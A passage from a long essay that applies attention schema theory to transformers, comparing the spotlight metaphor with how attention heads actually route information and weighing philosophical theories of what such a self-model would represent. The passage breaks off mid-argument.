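Attention schema theory defines attention by its influence on later processing, and a transformer's attention weights are a poor measure of that influence. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues noted in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that a token's effect on a head's output depends on its weight multiplied by the vector the head copies from it. In BERT, an early transformer, they found large weights on the markers that separate passages, but the vectors at those markers were small, particularly where the weights were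 large, and largely offset the weights. BERT also reduced the influence of common words by giving them small vectors, with no similar pattern in the weights.

Direction matters as well as length. Two vectors that point the same way reinforce each other, and two that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors in one measure:

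contribution = weight × (length of the token's vector / length of the total output) × cosine of the angle between them

The contributions of all tokens through all the heads in a layer add up to one, so they can be compared across heads, unlike raw weights. A contribution is negative if the token opposes the overall result.

To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four open models and blanked out what the heads would have copied from them. A good ranking should put the tokens whose removal most damages the model's predictions at the top and those whose removal hardly matters at the bottom. Ranking by contribution worked best in every comparison they report, and ranking by raw weight worked worst. They left out the sinks because deleting sinks disrupts a model in ways that have little to do with the tokens' meaning.

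Measuring influence instead of weight can move the spotlight to another word. Suppose that, in the four heads from the second row of the table, "Maria" is a sink whose vector is one-twentieth as long as each of the other two, and that all the vectors point the same way. "Maria" then supplies about 10 percent of the combined output, "phoned" 14 percent and "Tom" 76 percent. The spotlight would move from "Maria", which has the most weight, to "Tom", which has the most influence.

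A sink may still affect a head's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the sink's vector tends to point against the vectors of other tokens, and they argue that it actively cancels the small, irrelevant contributions that build up when a head spreads weight thinly. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that sinks carry global information. A summary of what the network is attending to can reasonably leave sinks out if they mainly limit how much other tokens contribute, but not if they carry information about the whole text.

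Another way to measure a head's influence is to switch it off. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the length of a head's output vectors as a first measure, then sets the output to zero to see what the head causes. Switching a head off is more direct than looking at attention weights, but it can understate the head's importance. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, think that when one head stops attending to a token, heads in later layers often start attending to it. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing a second "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text, they had to alter between 3 and 10 percent of the heads that could carry the name. When they held the other heads' attention weights fixed, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

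A head can also be influential without reading directly from the thing it represents. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that in models that count objects in pictures, some heads give most of their attention weight to the picture but do not encode a number, while others encode the number and give the picture less weight. A map of which heads attend to the objects in such a model would miss the heads that encode the number.

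### The spotlight and the transformer compared

| Feature | Spotlight | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of foci | One | Each head has its own weights for every token, and these can have several peaks |
| Exclusivity | Light on one thing leaves the rest dark | Tokens compete within a head, but heads in the same layer can favour different tokens |
| Movement over time | The beam travels from one thing to the next | Heads compute new weights for each token and can jump any distance |
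| Limited capacity | A fixed amount of light | Weights in a head add up to one, and the residual stream has a fixed size |
| Who directs it | An agent outside the beam | Matches between queries and keys |
| What is selected | A thing or a place | Some of the information stored at a token's position |

**Number of foci.** In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a 65-word passage three times. During the third showing, two heads in the sixth layer each gave weight to the matching places in both earlier copies, while two others favoured recent words. The layer had several foci at once, and so did single heads within it.

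The number of heads is only a rough guide to the number of things a network selects, since one head can do several jobs and several heads may share a single job. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained simplified stand-ins for a model's attention layers. When they allowed each learned pattern to use only one head, the stand-ins needed two to four times as many active patterns to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that the model spreads some patterns over several heads, but described the work as preliminary. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected this but had no confirmed example from a real language model. Thousands of heads might also feed a much smaller set of representations, such as the J-space, which consists of the representations a model is disposed to put into words.

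Softmax never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero, so even the competition within a head never fully excludes a token. The competition can still follow a strict order of priority, as in the apostrophe head, which uses an apostrophe if there is one and otherwise stays inactive. Luger and colleagues do not know how common this is because they have mostly studied one pair of tokens at a time, which hides any effect of the losing tokens. Researchers therefore know less about this competition than about any other part of a transformer, even though it is the part most similar to competition in the brain.

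The GPT-2 experiment also compared the model with 100 people, who saw the passages one word at a time and sometimes had to guess the next word. On the first showing of one passage, the people and the model tended to predict the same words well (a correlation of 0.87). On the second, the correlation fell to 0.24, because the people improved only gradually while the model became almost perfect. When Vaidya and colleagues adjusted the heads in the sixth layer to favour recent words, the model's performance became more like the people's. A description of attention that includes human forgetfulness would underestimate what even this small model can retrieve.

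Transformers have other limits. In the example of a single head, a score of 2.89 gave "Maria" a weight of 0.9 against two competitors. Against 999 competitors that each score zero, the same score gives a weight of less than 0.02, and it would have to rise to about 9.1 to restore the weight to 0.9. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that attention cannot stay sharp once a text becomes long enough. The residual stream is also crowded, because far more components write to it than it has dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They saw hints that some components clear out old information. These limits have a different source from human ones, but the spotlight model's idea of a scarce resource can refer to them.

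A transformer can process all the positions in a prompt at once, each with its own attention weights, so no spotlight moves from one position to the next. Writing a reply is closer to a moving spotlight, because the model produces one token at a time and the weights can shift as the text changes topic. For example, a model comparing two contracts may draw mostly on the first for one paragraph and mostly on the second for the next. But an attention head needs no travel time, and can shift from the previous word to one 10,000 tokens back in a single step.

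Kamath and colleagues traced why heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to the right option in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model had already marked "1945" internally as a correct answer. Certain heads favoured positions with that mark by default, and favoured them more strongly when the text called for an answer. When the researchers moved the mark to another option, the model's answer shifted too. The need for an answer acts somewhat like a person's goal, and the mark acts somewhat like a conspicuous object. The network's earlier layers produce both, and no separate operator combines them. A spotlight model that assumes someone is directing the light is therefore wrong about how the network selects information, although it correctly implies that current goals affect what is selected.

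**What is selected.** A token's position can contain information that has little to do with the token. Luger and colleagues found an example in a text about a trip to Zambia. When the model reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", one head gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, which suggests that the head responds to a country that does not fit the rest of the text. A spotlight on "a" would show the right position but wrongly imply that the network was using the word itself.

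Attention to the same word can lead to opposite answers. Kamath and colleagues asked the model in separate prompts whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. A different group of heads at the colour word gave weight to "banana" in each case. One group responds when the colour fits and pushes the model toward "yes", and the other responds when it does not fit and pushes toward "no". When the researchers replaced the internal signal for yellow with one for red, the weight moved from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "no", though a spotlight would have stayed on "banana" throughout.

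## How wrong can an attention schema be?

A spotlight model leaves out a transformer's thousands of attention heads and shows a single focus, though the heads may have several. Neither fault rules it out as an attention schema, because Graziano thinks every model in the brain is inaccurate. But he also expects a schema to change when attention changes, to include information about what attention does, and to improve the control of attention. A model's level of detail doesn't determine whether it meets these requirements.

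### What Graziano allows a schema to get wrong

The arm schema, as Graziano describes it, leaves out bones and tendons, so it depicts a shell that moves like an arm but has nothing inside to move it. No physical object could be like that, which makes the model physically incoherent as well as incomplete, but the brain can still use it to control the arm.

The visual system also represents white light as bright and nearly colourless, although it is a mixture of many wavelengths. Learning about the mixture doesn't change how white looks. Graziano also counts the beam that people seem to attribute to gaze as a useful falsehood. In one experiment, participants judged which of several faces was more attentive to an object. Motion from the faces to the object biased their answers, even though it was too faint for them to notice.

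According to the theory, the attention schema is wrong in a similar way, because it depicts attention as a mental grip with no physical parts. Graziano compares such a model to a police sketch. A detective who took the sketch literally would look for "a flat man made of graphite", and one who dismissed it as an illusion would overlook a real suspect. Graziano therefore prefers to call the schema a caricature, because a caricature simplifies and distorts something real for a purpose.

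An attention schema may even have to omit detail. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* (Rorot, 2021) reviews theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. In these theories the brain minimises complexity minus accuracy, so extra detail in a model is worthwhile only if it improves predictions enough to offset the added complexity. Dołęga and Dewhurst, who developed a version of attention schema theory along these lines, treat a sparse schema as a requirement. A schema that recorded every small fluctuation in attention would risk fitting noise.

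A schema can also be plainly wrong. If a person puts a hand under a table, their sense of where the hand is starts to drift within about half a minute. Graziano expects the attention schema to make errors too, and he thinks it has made one when someone attends to a faint stimulus without being aware of it.

### What a schema has to get right

Such slips are exceptions in a model that normally follows its target closely. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) imagines a man, Bob, who closes his eyes and describes an appendage attached to his right shoulder. Bob cannot describe its muscles, and a laboratory trick can make him misplace it. But his model matches the movement of his right arm "a good 98% of the time" (an illustrative figure), so Graziano concludes that it is a model of his right arm and not of a leg. An attention schema should vary with attention in much the same way.

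The schema should follow the current state of attention and also predict how attention is about to change and what effects it will have. General beliefs about the mind, which people may form from the schema, are not enough.

Errors in the schema should also make attention harder to control. Graziano (2016), in *Consciousness Engineered*, compares a schema that has failed to update to an anaesthetised arm. People can still move the arm to some degree, because a model is only one part of a controller, but outside forces disturb its movement more easily. He predicts that attention without awareness will be unstable for the same reason.

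Webb, Kean and Graziano tested this prediction with a visual cue that drew people's attention to one side of a screen. They measured attention to the cue by response times, much as Posner's group had. In one condition, a masking image kept participants from noticing the cue. Their attention to it then rose and fell significantly more over time than when they noticed it. The two conditions needed different masks, so a weaker signal from the unnoticed cue could also explain the instability. Even so, the prediction limits how inaccurate the theory allows a schema to be, because a schema that is wrong about the current state of attention should make control worse.

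### Missing detail, false structure and failure to track

Under attention schema theory, some of the spotlight model's errors are more serious than others. The least serious is leaving out detail, such as the attention heads, because the human schema also leaves out neurons.

The spotlight model also includes false claims, including that attention has a single focus and that an agent directs it. To see the effect of these errors, suppose a language model is comparing two contracts, and someone has measured how much each contract influences what the language model writes at four stages. The figures are invented. The last two columns compare a spotlight with a more detailed model of attention that stopped updating after the first stage.

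| Stage | Actual influence (first / second contract) | Spotlight | Detailed model that has stopped updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% / 20% | First contract | 80% / 20% |
| 2 | 60% / 40% | First contract | 80% / 20% |
| 3 | 30% / 70% | Second contract | 80% / 20% |
| 4 | 10% / 90% | Second contract | 80% / 20% |

The detailed model has the right structure, since it allows both contracts some influence. It is exactly correct at the first stage and wrong at every later stage. The spotlight never gives the right proportions, but it always picks out the contract with more influence. If the spotlight changes because the influence changes, it is a much better candidate for a schema than the detailed model.

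The single focus can still cause trouble. The spotlight is the same at the first and second stages, although the second contract's influence has doubled. This is harmless if the network should act the same way at both stages. But if it should suppress the second contract once that contract has more than a third of the influence, the spotlight doesn't show when that happens. Whether false structure is tolerable therefore depends on the purpose. The softer description common in everyday writing, of a main focus with some attention left over, would work better here than a strict spotlight.

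The theory allows an attention schema to fail to track attention occasionally, but not routinely. Suppose the language model writes that it is turning to the second contract, and its internal spotlight moves there because a person who wrote those words would be attending to it. The first contract, however, still has most of the influence. If this happened occasionally, it would resemble the drifting hand under the table. If it happened whenever the wording and the network's attention differed, the spotlight would be tracking the wording rather than the attention.

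The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary text, because a mention of the second contract is likely to shift both the network's attention and its representation of what a writer is attending to. That attention and that representation could then change together almost always without either affecting the other. A fairer test would be to change the network's attention while keeping the text the same, and check whether the spotlight moves.

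### The case for tolerance

The human attention schema seems to be inaccurate in the same way as a spotlight model of a transformer, because it represents many parallel competitions in the brain as one diffuse thing. If it can be this inaccurate and still be the brain's attention schema, it is hard to see why a transformer's thousands of attention heads should count against a spotlight schema.

Farrell and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that can predict attention, its own or another's, can predict behaviour better, because attention shapes behaviour whatever its mechanism. They cite multiple attention heads as an example of an implementation detail that doesn't affect this principle.

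This is a good argument for ignoring the mechanism but a weaker one for borrowing a human schema, because two systems that both have attention can differ in what their attention does. Graziano's list of what a schema should contain includes how fast attention moves, how widely it can spread and what it can accomplish. A transformer may differ from a person in all of these. A schema that assumed human speed and human forgetfulness would make wrong predictions even about GPT-2, however little GPT-2's mechanism mattered. How often those errors would affect control is an empirical question.

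### Why errors need a target

Calling something a crude model of a transformer's attention assumes that it is a model of that attention. A police sketch with the wrong nose is still a sketch of the suspect, because a witness was trying to describe him. If an artist who had never heard of the suspect drew a face from imagination, it would not be a sketch of him, even if it happened to look like him. Graziano allows models to be inaccurate, but that cannot establish that something is a model of a transformer's attention, since all his examples are models that already have some connection to an arm, to light or to attention.

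Farrell and colleagues trained the schema in their networks to predict the network's own attention. Even if such a schema were very inaccurate, there would be little doubt that it was about that attention. A language model can learn how people describe attention without this kind of training. Ordinary training corrects its next-token predictions whether or not the model has any information about its own attention. The argument from independence of implementation shows that a transformer could benefit from an attention schema, but not that a spotlight model learned from text is one.

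Graziano adds that the arm schema is automatic and "not culturally learned". A spotlight model learned from text is clearly culturally learned. That alone should not disqualify it, because a trained network computes its representations automatically, whatever their origin, and training could have connected the spotlight model to the network's own attention. But its cultural origin removes one reason to expect such a connection.

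Graziano discusses a view he calls hard illusionism, in which people claim to be conscious because of a model that represents nothing real, which they may have learned from their culture. He thinks this is unlikely because evolution would hardly shape the brain to spend energy on models of things that do not exist, and because people in nearly all cultures seem to have a similar model. Neither reason applies to a language model. It is trained to predict human writing, so a representation of human attention is useful even if nothing in the network corresponds to it. Different language models could also easily acquire the same representation, because they learn from similar text.

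### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains the best-known theorem that appears to support inferring a model from successful control, but its proof establishes much less than the title states. If every good controller must contain a model of what it controls, then a network that controls its attention well must have a model of its attention, and the only question left is how crude that model is. Graziano reasons similarly when he infers that many mammals and birds must have attention schemas because they can direct their attention.

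One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind vary from shot to shot, and the hunter's brain, which is the regulator, has to compensate so that the outcome stays the same. They call the set of possible events in the regulator R, the events in the rest of the system S, and the outcomes Z. R and S together determine Z. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it minimises the entropy of the outcomes:

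H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied and more evenly spread. It measures how consistent the outcomes are rather than how good they are, so a hunter who missed every time would also score zero.

The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy is related to the system by a mapping, h: S → R. In other words, each state of the system has exactly one response. The proof has two steps:

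1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by favouring the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator has no room for such an improvement, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
2. The regulator can therefore drop all but one of those responses without changing the result. What is left is a mapping from states to responses.

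A mapping can send many states to one response. For example, a regulator that keeps a reader's attention on a book might do nothing when attention is on the page and pull it back when it moves to a phone or the view from the window. If this always works, the outcome is always the same, so the regulator is optimal. It then counts as a model of the reader's attention in Conant and Ashby's sense, although it responds to the phone and the window in the same way.

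A caricature can merge two states without making the regulator any worse if the same response is best for both. In the contracts example, a spotlight model can treat the first two stages as one if the same response is best at both, but not if the second contract should be suppressed at the second stage. In their summary, Conant and Ashby describe the regulator as isomorphic with the system. That would normally mean a one-to-one correspondence, but their theorem allows much cruder mappings.

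### How little the theorem proves

Conant and Ashby point out that some regulators are just as successful without being models. The theorem excludes these only as unnecessarily complex. Evolution and machine learning both produce systems with plenty of unnecessary complexity, so the exception may cover most cases of interest. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

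*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, objects to the theorem's notion of a model. The proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so a regulator that just copied the state to its output could count as a model of the system. So could one that always gave the same response, provided that response was always best. More generally, the theorem shows at most that a regulator behaves as if it had worked out the system's state and then chosen a response, not that anything inside the regulator represents that state. An attention schema has to be an internal representation, so the theorem cannot show that a system has one.

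People still draw such conclusions from the theorem. The theories in Rorot's review explain attention as the brain managing its estimates of how reliable different signals are. Rorot cites the theorem to argue that if the brain does this, it must somehow model those estimates. Others have used the theorem to argue for machine consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects that argument on the grounds that a thermostat also contains a model in the relevant sense, and nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious. But the paper accepts that regulation requires an internal model, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved.

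Stronger results exist, but they require stronger conditions. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares the theorem with the internal model principle, which control theorists developed in the 1970s. Under that principle, a controller that regulates perfectly against a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Few real controllers are perfect, and the proofs need further assumptions about the system.

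*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the theorem in a different way. It considers a regulator that makes optimal decisions, receives information in stages, and keeps as little as possible from one stage to the next. If later information can determine which of many problems the regulator must solve, it has to store something equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, because the facts it will need depend on information it has not yet received. A language model that reads a long document before it sees the question is in a somewhat similar position. But it is not optimal, and a standard transformer can go back to any earlier token instead of relying on a minimal summary. The questions are also usually about the document, so even if the argument applied perfectly, it would imply a model of the document's subject, not of the network's attention.

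Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take yet another approach. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The proof starts from a set of safe combinations of agent and environment, chosen so that a system that starts in the set always stays in it and the goal is always met. For each state of the agent, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can safely accompany it:

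beliefs(x) = all environment states y for which the combination (x, y) is in the safe set

Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. If its safe set pairs "heating" with temperatures from 19 to 22 and "off" with temperatures from 21 to 25, an observer can interpret "heating" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed this way always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information.

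The result covers every good regulator, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. At the other extreme is a detective, whose state changes with each clue as suspects are ruled out. Many systems fall between the two. The proof that a regulator has a model in this sense therefore leaves open the important question of how much the model varies with the thing it is supposed to represent.

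The proof also doesn't identify what is being modeled. Virgo and colleagues stress that the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real, but that the observer chooses the interpretation. An agent that could regulate either of two environments can be interpreted as having a model of either one. By this standard, one observer could treat the same spotlight as a model of a network's attention while another treats it as a model of human attention.

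## What would make the spotlight a model of the network and not of people?

If one observer can treat a spotlight as a model of a network's attention and another can treat it as a model of human attention, something other than the observer has to determine which it is. Suppose, similarly, that a shop sells an accurate street map of Milwaukee as a map of Chicago. The map would mislead a visitor to Chicago but would work well for someone in Milwaukee. We can't tell which city it is a map of by counting its errors, because the number of errors depends on which city we compare it with.

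### Target and content

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, distinguishes a representation's content from its target. The content is what the representation depicts, which for this map is the streets of Milwaukee. The target is what it is supposed to depict on a particular occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two. Cummins argues that whatever determines the target must be independent of the content, because otherwise the two would always match and no representation could be wrong.

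Cummins's main example is a chess program that looks ahead. It needs a representation of the board after a certain series of moves, but it constructs one of a different position, which is a stalemate, and so rejects a move for a bad reason. The data describe the stalemate accurately, but they are an error because the program uses them to describe the position after the planned moves. In a simpler case, a program has a variable called CURRENT_POSITION and treats whatever is stored there as the current position, whether or not it is. Cummins calls a mechanism that fixes a target in this way an intender, although it need not have intentions in the ordinary sense.

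On this account, a representation can be true and still be an error. People recognise letters more easily in words or pronounceable non-words than alone. In Cummins's example, an exam asks for the best description of this effect. A student who has stored only the part about words gives a true answer, but it is the wrong one because the best description also includes non-words.

Suppose a network is processing a story about a lawyer who has just turned to the second of two contracts. The text-learned spotlight is on the second contract, but the first still has 70 percent of the influence on what the network writes. The spotlight is correct if its target is the lawyer's attention, but wrong if its target is the network's. It can be a caricature of the network's attention only in the second case, since a caricature is inaccurate about its own target. Philosophers disagree about what determines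 a model's target, and their theories imply different answers for the spotlight.

### Information about two things at once

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. In Fred Dretske's strict 1981 version, a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, it is certain to be so.

To apply this, suppose that the spotlight always matches the attention of the person in the text. In 95 percent of ordinary cases, the contract that person is attending to is also the one with most influence in the network. The spotlight then matches the network's attention 95 percent of the time too. If each contract is in focus half the time, the information that the spotlight (S) carries about the network's dominant contract (N) is

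I(S; N) = 1 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.71 bits

out of a possible 1 bit. A researcher who measured only this might conclude that the network had a good model of its own attention. But let P be the contract the person is attending to. For anyone who already knows P, the spotlight adds nothing about the network:

I(S; N | P) = 0

By Dretske's strict standard, this spotlight carries information about the person's attention and none of the required kind about the network's.

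The strict standard is hard to accept because it implies that a signal that is occasionally wrong doesn't carry the information at all. Looser standards face what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse in poor light can also cause. If content is just whatever causes the state, the state represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is never mistaken. Likewise, a spotlight that moved in response to either the lawyer's attention or the network's would represent "what the lawyer or the network is attending to" and could not misrepresent either of them.

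Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and any property a researcher cares about. So some activity in a very large transformer will probably correlate with its attention by chance.

The network also has no direct contact with the lawyer. It receives only words, and as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, people often use words about things that are absent, past or invented. A fictional detective, for example, has no actual attention, so nothing can carry information about it. The spotlight might therefore be a model of the patterns in how people write about attention, rather than of the network's attention or human attention.

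In 1986 Dretske revised his theory so that a state means what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" carries no information about the tank, but it is still wrong because its function is to indicate the fuel level. This solves the problem of error by making a state's meaning depend on where its function comes from.

### What training preserved

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that a representation's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. An organ's function is usually whatever its predecessors did that helped their owners survive and reproduce. In a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection because it strengthens connections that improve the network's score.

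Two leading defenders of this approach, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, disagree about which function determines what a signal represents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. For Millikan, the signal in the frog's brain represents food, because food is what the rest of the frog needs when it acts on the signal. Neander argues that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the function of the frog's visual system is to respond to such things.

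Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, holds that what a representation ought to correspond to depends on its user and its proper use, not on whatever use it happens to get. In a transformer, the users are later layers. If the spotlight is on a letter that a character is reading, later layers can lower the probability that she hears the door. This works when the spotlight matches her attention, regardless of the network's own attention. On Millikan's theory, the spotlight is therefore about the character. To be about the network, it would need another use that succeeds only if the spotlight matches the network's attention. For example, later layers might use it to stop attention heads from drawing on a contract that the network has finished with. Training would also need to have preserved the spotlight partly because of that use.

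Under Neander's theory, what the spotlight represents depends on the layers that produce it. If those layers respond to phrases such as "turned to" and "lost interest in", the spotlight represents either those phrases or the human attention that explains why people write them. It could represent the network's attention only if those layers have the function of responding to what the attention heads are doing.

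*Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (Godfrey-Smith, 1998) notes that these theories are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend on its history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a human being. On the classic versions of the theory, the copy's brain states represent nothing, because evolution didn't shape them. The equivalent for a transformer would be a network with random weights that happened to match a trained network's exactly. It would behave identically, but on those versions its spotlight would have no target.

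Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, accepts that such a copy has no representations at first, but thinks it would soon acquire them. Once some of its behaviour has been reinforced or has helped the copy persist, that behaviour has a function. In his example, a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile. Making the parent smile is then a function of the clapping, whether or not evolution selected for it. So a spotlight could acquire a function from quite recent events.

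### Resemblance that does some work

A map guides people because its lines are arranged like the streets. Structural theories of representation start from such matches, but a match alone establishes very little. The British survey of India was a huge achievement even though, as Shea remarks, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to India's towns, rivers and mountains under some rule for pairing them up. In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) therefore require the resemblance to be the "fuel of success", meaning that the system succeeds because of it.

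Shea gives testable conditions for this. The system's processing has to respond to a relation among its internal states, and the matching relation in the world has to matter for the system's tasks. The match must also help to explain how the system performs those tasks. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and according to several models of navigation, the rat's brain uses these links to find short routes. By contrast, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, which can be ranked by how high off the ground the predator usually is. The ranking doesn't represent anything, because the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them.

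Cummins uses a driverless car to illustrate how the use of a representation determines its target. As the wheels turn, a pin runs along a slot in a card, and bends in the slot steer the car round bends in a track. If an engineer builds a car for one track and inserts a card cut for another, the car hits the walls. The card is then a bad map of the track the car is on, even though it matches the other track perfectly.

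The text-learned spotlight probably somewhat resembles both human attention and the network's. In each, one thing often has more influence than the rest, and that thing can change. To apply the structural theory, we have to determine which of these resemblances explains the network's success.

Williams describes an experiment that could answer this kind of question about geography. Researchers would adjust a model's internal layout of countries and cities, either toward the true relations between countries and capitals or toward word statistics. The two can differ, since "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. If adjusting toward the true relations improves performance more, the model is relying on a match with the world. To test the spotlight the same way, researchers would choose cases where the lawyer's attention differs from the network's,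 and push the spotlight toward each in turn.

Experiments on geography offer a partial precedent. In 2023 Chen and colleagues pushed two language models' representations of cities away from the correct coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the country each city is in. Pushing them toward the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that the experiments tested only the match with real locations, so a match with word statistics could explain the result as well or better. A study that only adjusted the spotlight toward the network's attention would have the same weakness.

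### Models without a user

In science, somebody usually decides what a model represents. Michael Weisberg's *Simulation and Similarity* (2013) discusses a scale model of San Francisco Bay that engineers built to study plans for damming the bay. Weisberg argues that the modeller's intentions determine what the model represents, which parts of it to ignore and how close the fit has to be. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen illustrate a related theory with a machine that pumps coloured water between tanks to simulate an economy. The user chooses which country's economy the machine represents, such as Britain's or Guatemala's, and uses a key to translate litres of water into sums of money.

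Taken literally, these accounts imply that the spotlight isn't a model of anything for the network, because the network contains no one, such as an economist, who uses it as a model. Researchers who found a spotlight in a transformer could use it as a model of the transformer's attention, but it would then be their model. Cummins likewise distinguishes what a representation means to a system from what it means to people.

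Putting a small user inside the network would only move the problem, because we would then have to explain how that user's intentions come to be about the network's attention. Shea describes this regress for words. The word "cat" plausibly means cats because it makes people think of cats, but their thoughts cannot get their meaning the same way.

An intender avoids the regress. If a later part of the network treats whatever the spotlight contains as the network's current attention, much as the chess program treats the contents of CURRENT_POSITION as the current position, then the spotlight's target is the network's attention and nobody has to intend anything. Training again gives that part its job, so the question is again about functions.

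The idea of a key is still useful. Millikan objects to Cummins that a pattern can depict any chess position under a suitable key, or way of reading it, so its content depends on the key that the system's other parts are designed to use. How wrong the spotlight is therefore depends on how later layers respond to it. Suppose it is on the second contract. If later layers respond as though the first contract had no influence, the spotlight falsely represents the second as the only influence. If they respond as though the second merely had the most influence, the spotlight may not contain an error.

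### Changing the routing and changing the text

Human attention, the wording and the network's attention tend to change together in ordinary text. A two-way test separates them. Suppose researchers have found an activation pattern that seems to represent the focus, and the network is processing a passage that ends with the lawyer turning to the first contract.

They change the routing by intervening on the attention heads so that the second contract's influence rises from 20 to 70 percent, without changing any words. They change the text by replacing "first" with "second" in the last sentence, while keeping the original routing. After each change, they check whether the spotlight moves.

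| Routing changes, text stays the same | Text changes, routing stays the same | What the spotlight follows |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Stays | The network's attention |
| Stays | Moves | The person's attention, or the wording |
| Moves | Moves | Both, or something affected by both |
| Stays | Stays | Neither, at least in this passage |

Both interventions have complications. A head's attention weights are a poor guide to its influence, so researchers would have to measure what the head contributes. Fixing the attention weights while changing a word doesn't fully hold the routing fixed, because the vectors that the heads copy will have changed.

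A more serious problem is that routing also affects what information the network receives. If the heads bring in a lot of information about the second contract, the network might represent the lawyer as having turned to it. The spotlight would then move even if it modeled only her attention. Researchers could guard against this with a passage in which she locked the second contract in a safe that morning and has not thought about it since. More information about its clauses should not suggest that she is attending to it, so if the spotlight still moved, that would be better evidence that it is linked to the network's attention.

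To show whether the spotlight follows the lawyer's attention or the wording, the passage needs the two to indicate different contracts, and changing "first" to "second" doesn't do this. Instead, she might run her finger down the first contract, line by line, while wondering whether she had already signed the other one. A spotlight that follows people's attention should go to the other contract, while one that follows phrases about reading should stay on the first.

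Passages with several people can also help tell the two kinds of model apart. If the lawyer is reading the first contract and her client is reading the second, a model of human attention needs a separate value for each of them, but the network's own attention at that point is a single pattern of influence. If the network's representation has one value for the lawyer and another for the client, it is mainly a model of people, though the network might also assign a value to itself.

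The two-way test measures whether the spotlight tracks the routing, but tracking alone doesn't determine what the spotlight is a model of. The stuck fuel gauge still has the function of following the fuel level, even though it fails to. Likewise, a spotlight that ignored the routing could be a very bad model of the network's attention, if its function were to follow that routing. And a spotlight that followed the routing perfectly might be like the ranking of the vervets' calls, a match that nothing uses. Researchers would therefore also have to move the spotlight itself and see what changes. If only the network's predictions about the lawyer change, the network is using the spotlight to model the lawyer. If the attention heads also shift, and the shift helps the network with its task, that is evidence that the network uses the spotlight to control its own attention.

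### Origin and present target

A spotlight's origin in human writing matters less than it may seem to. Shea points out that children often learn "one, two, three" by rote, as a string of sounds that at first means nothing to them. They get the order from other people, but when they later use it to count, they rely on the correspondence between the order of the words and the order of the numbers. The list then models the order of the numbers rather than the adult speech it came from.

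Some theories do hold that the origin of a representation matters. Externalist theories of meaning make meaning depend on a system's relations to things outside it, and they emphasise physical action, social life or inquiry constrained by the truth. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that language models instead acquire their representations by predicting text. This is a reason to doubt that a text-only model represents coconuts or lawyers, but a weaker reason to doubt that it represents its own attention. The network has direct causal contact with its attention, because every layer receives what the heads in earlier layers have copied. However, the example of the brain's blood flow shows that causal contact is not enough for representation.

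### What next-token training selects for

The best argument that the spotlight is about people starts from the way developers train language models. In the main stage of training, the network's error on each token is

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

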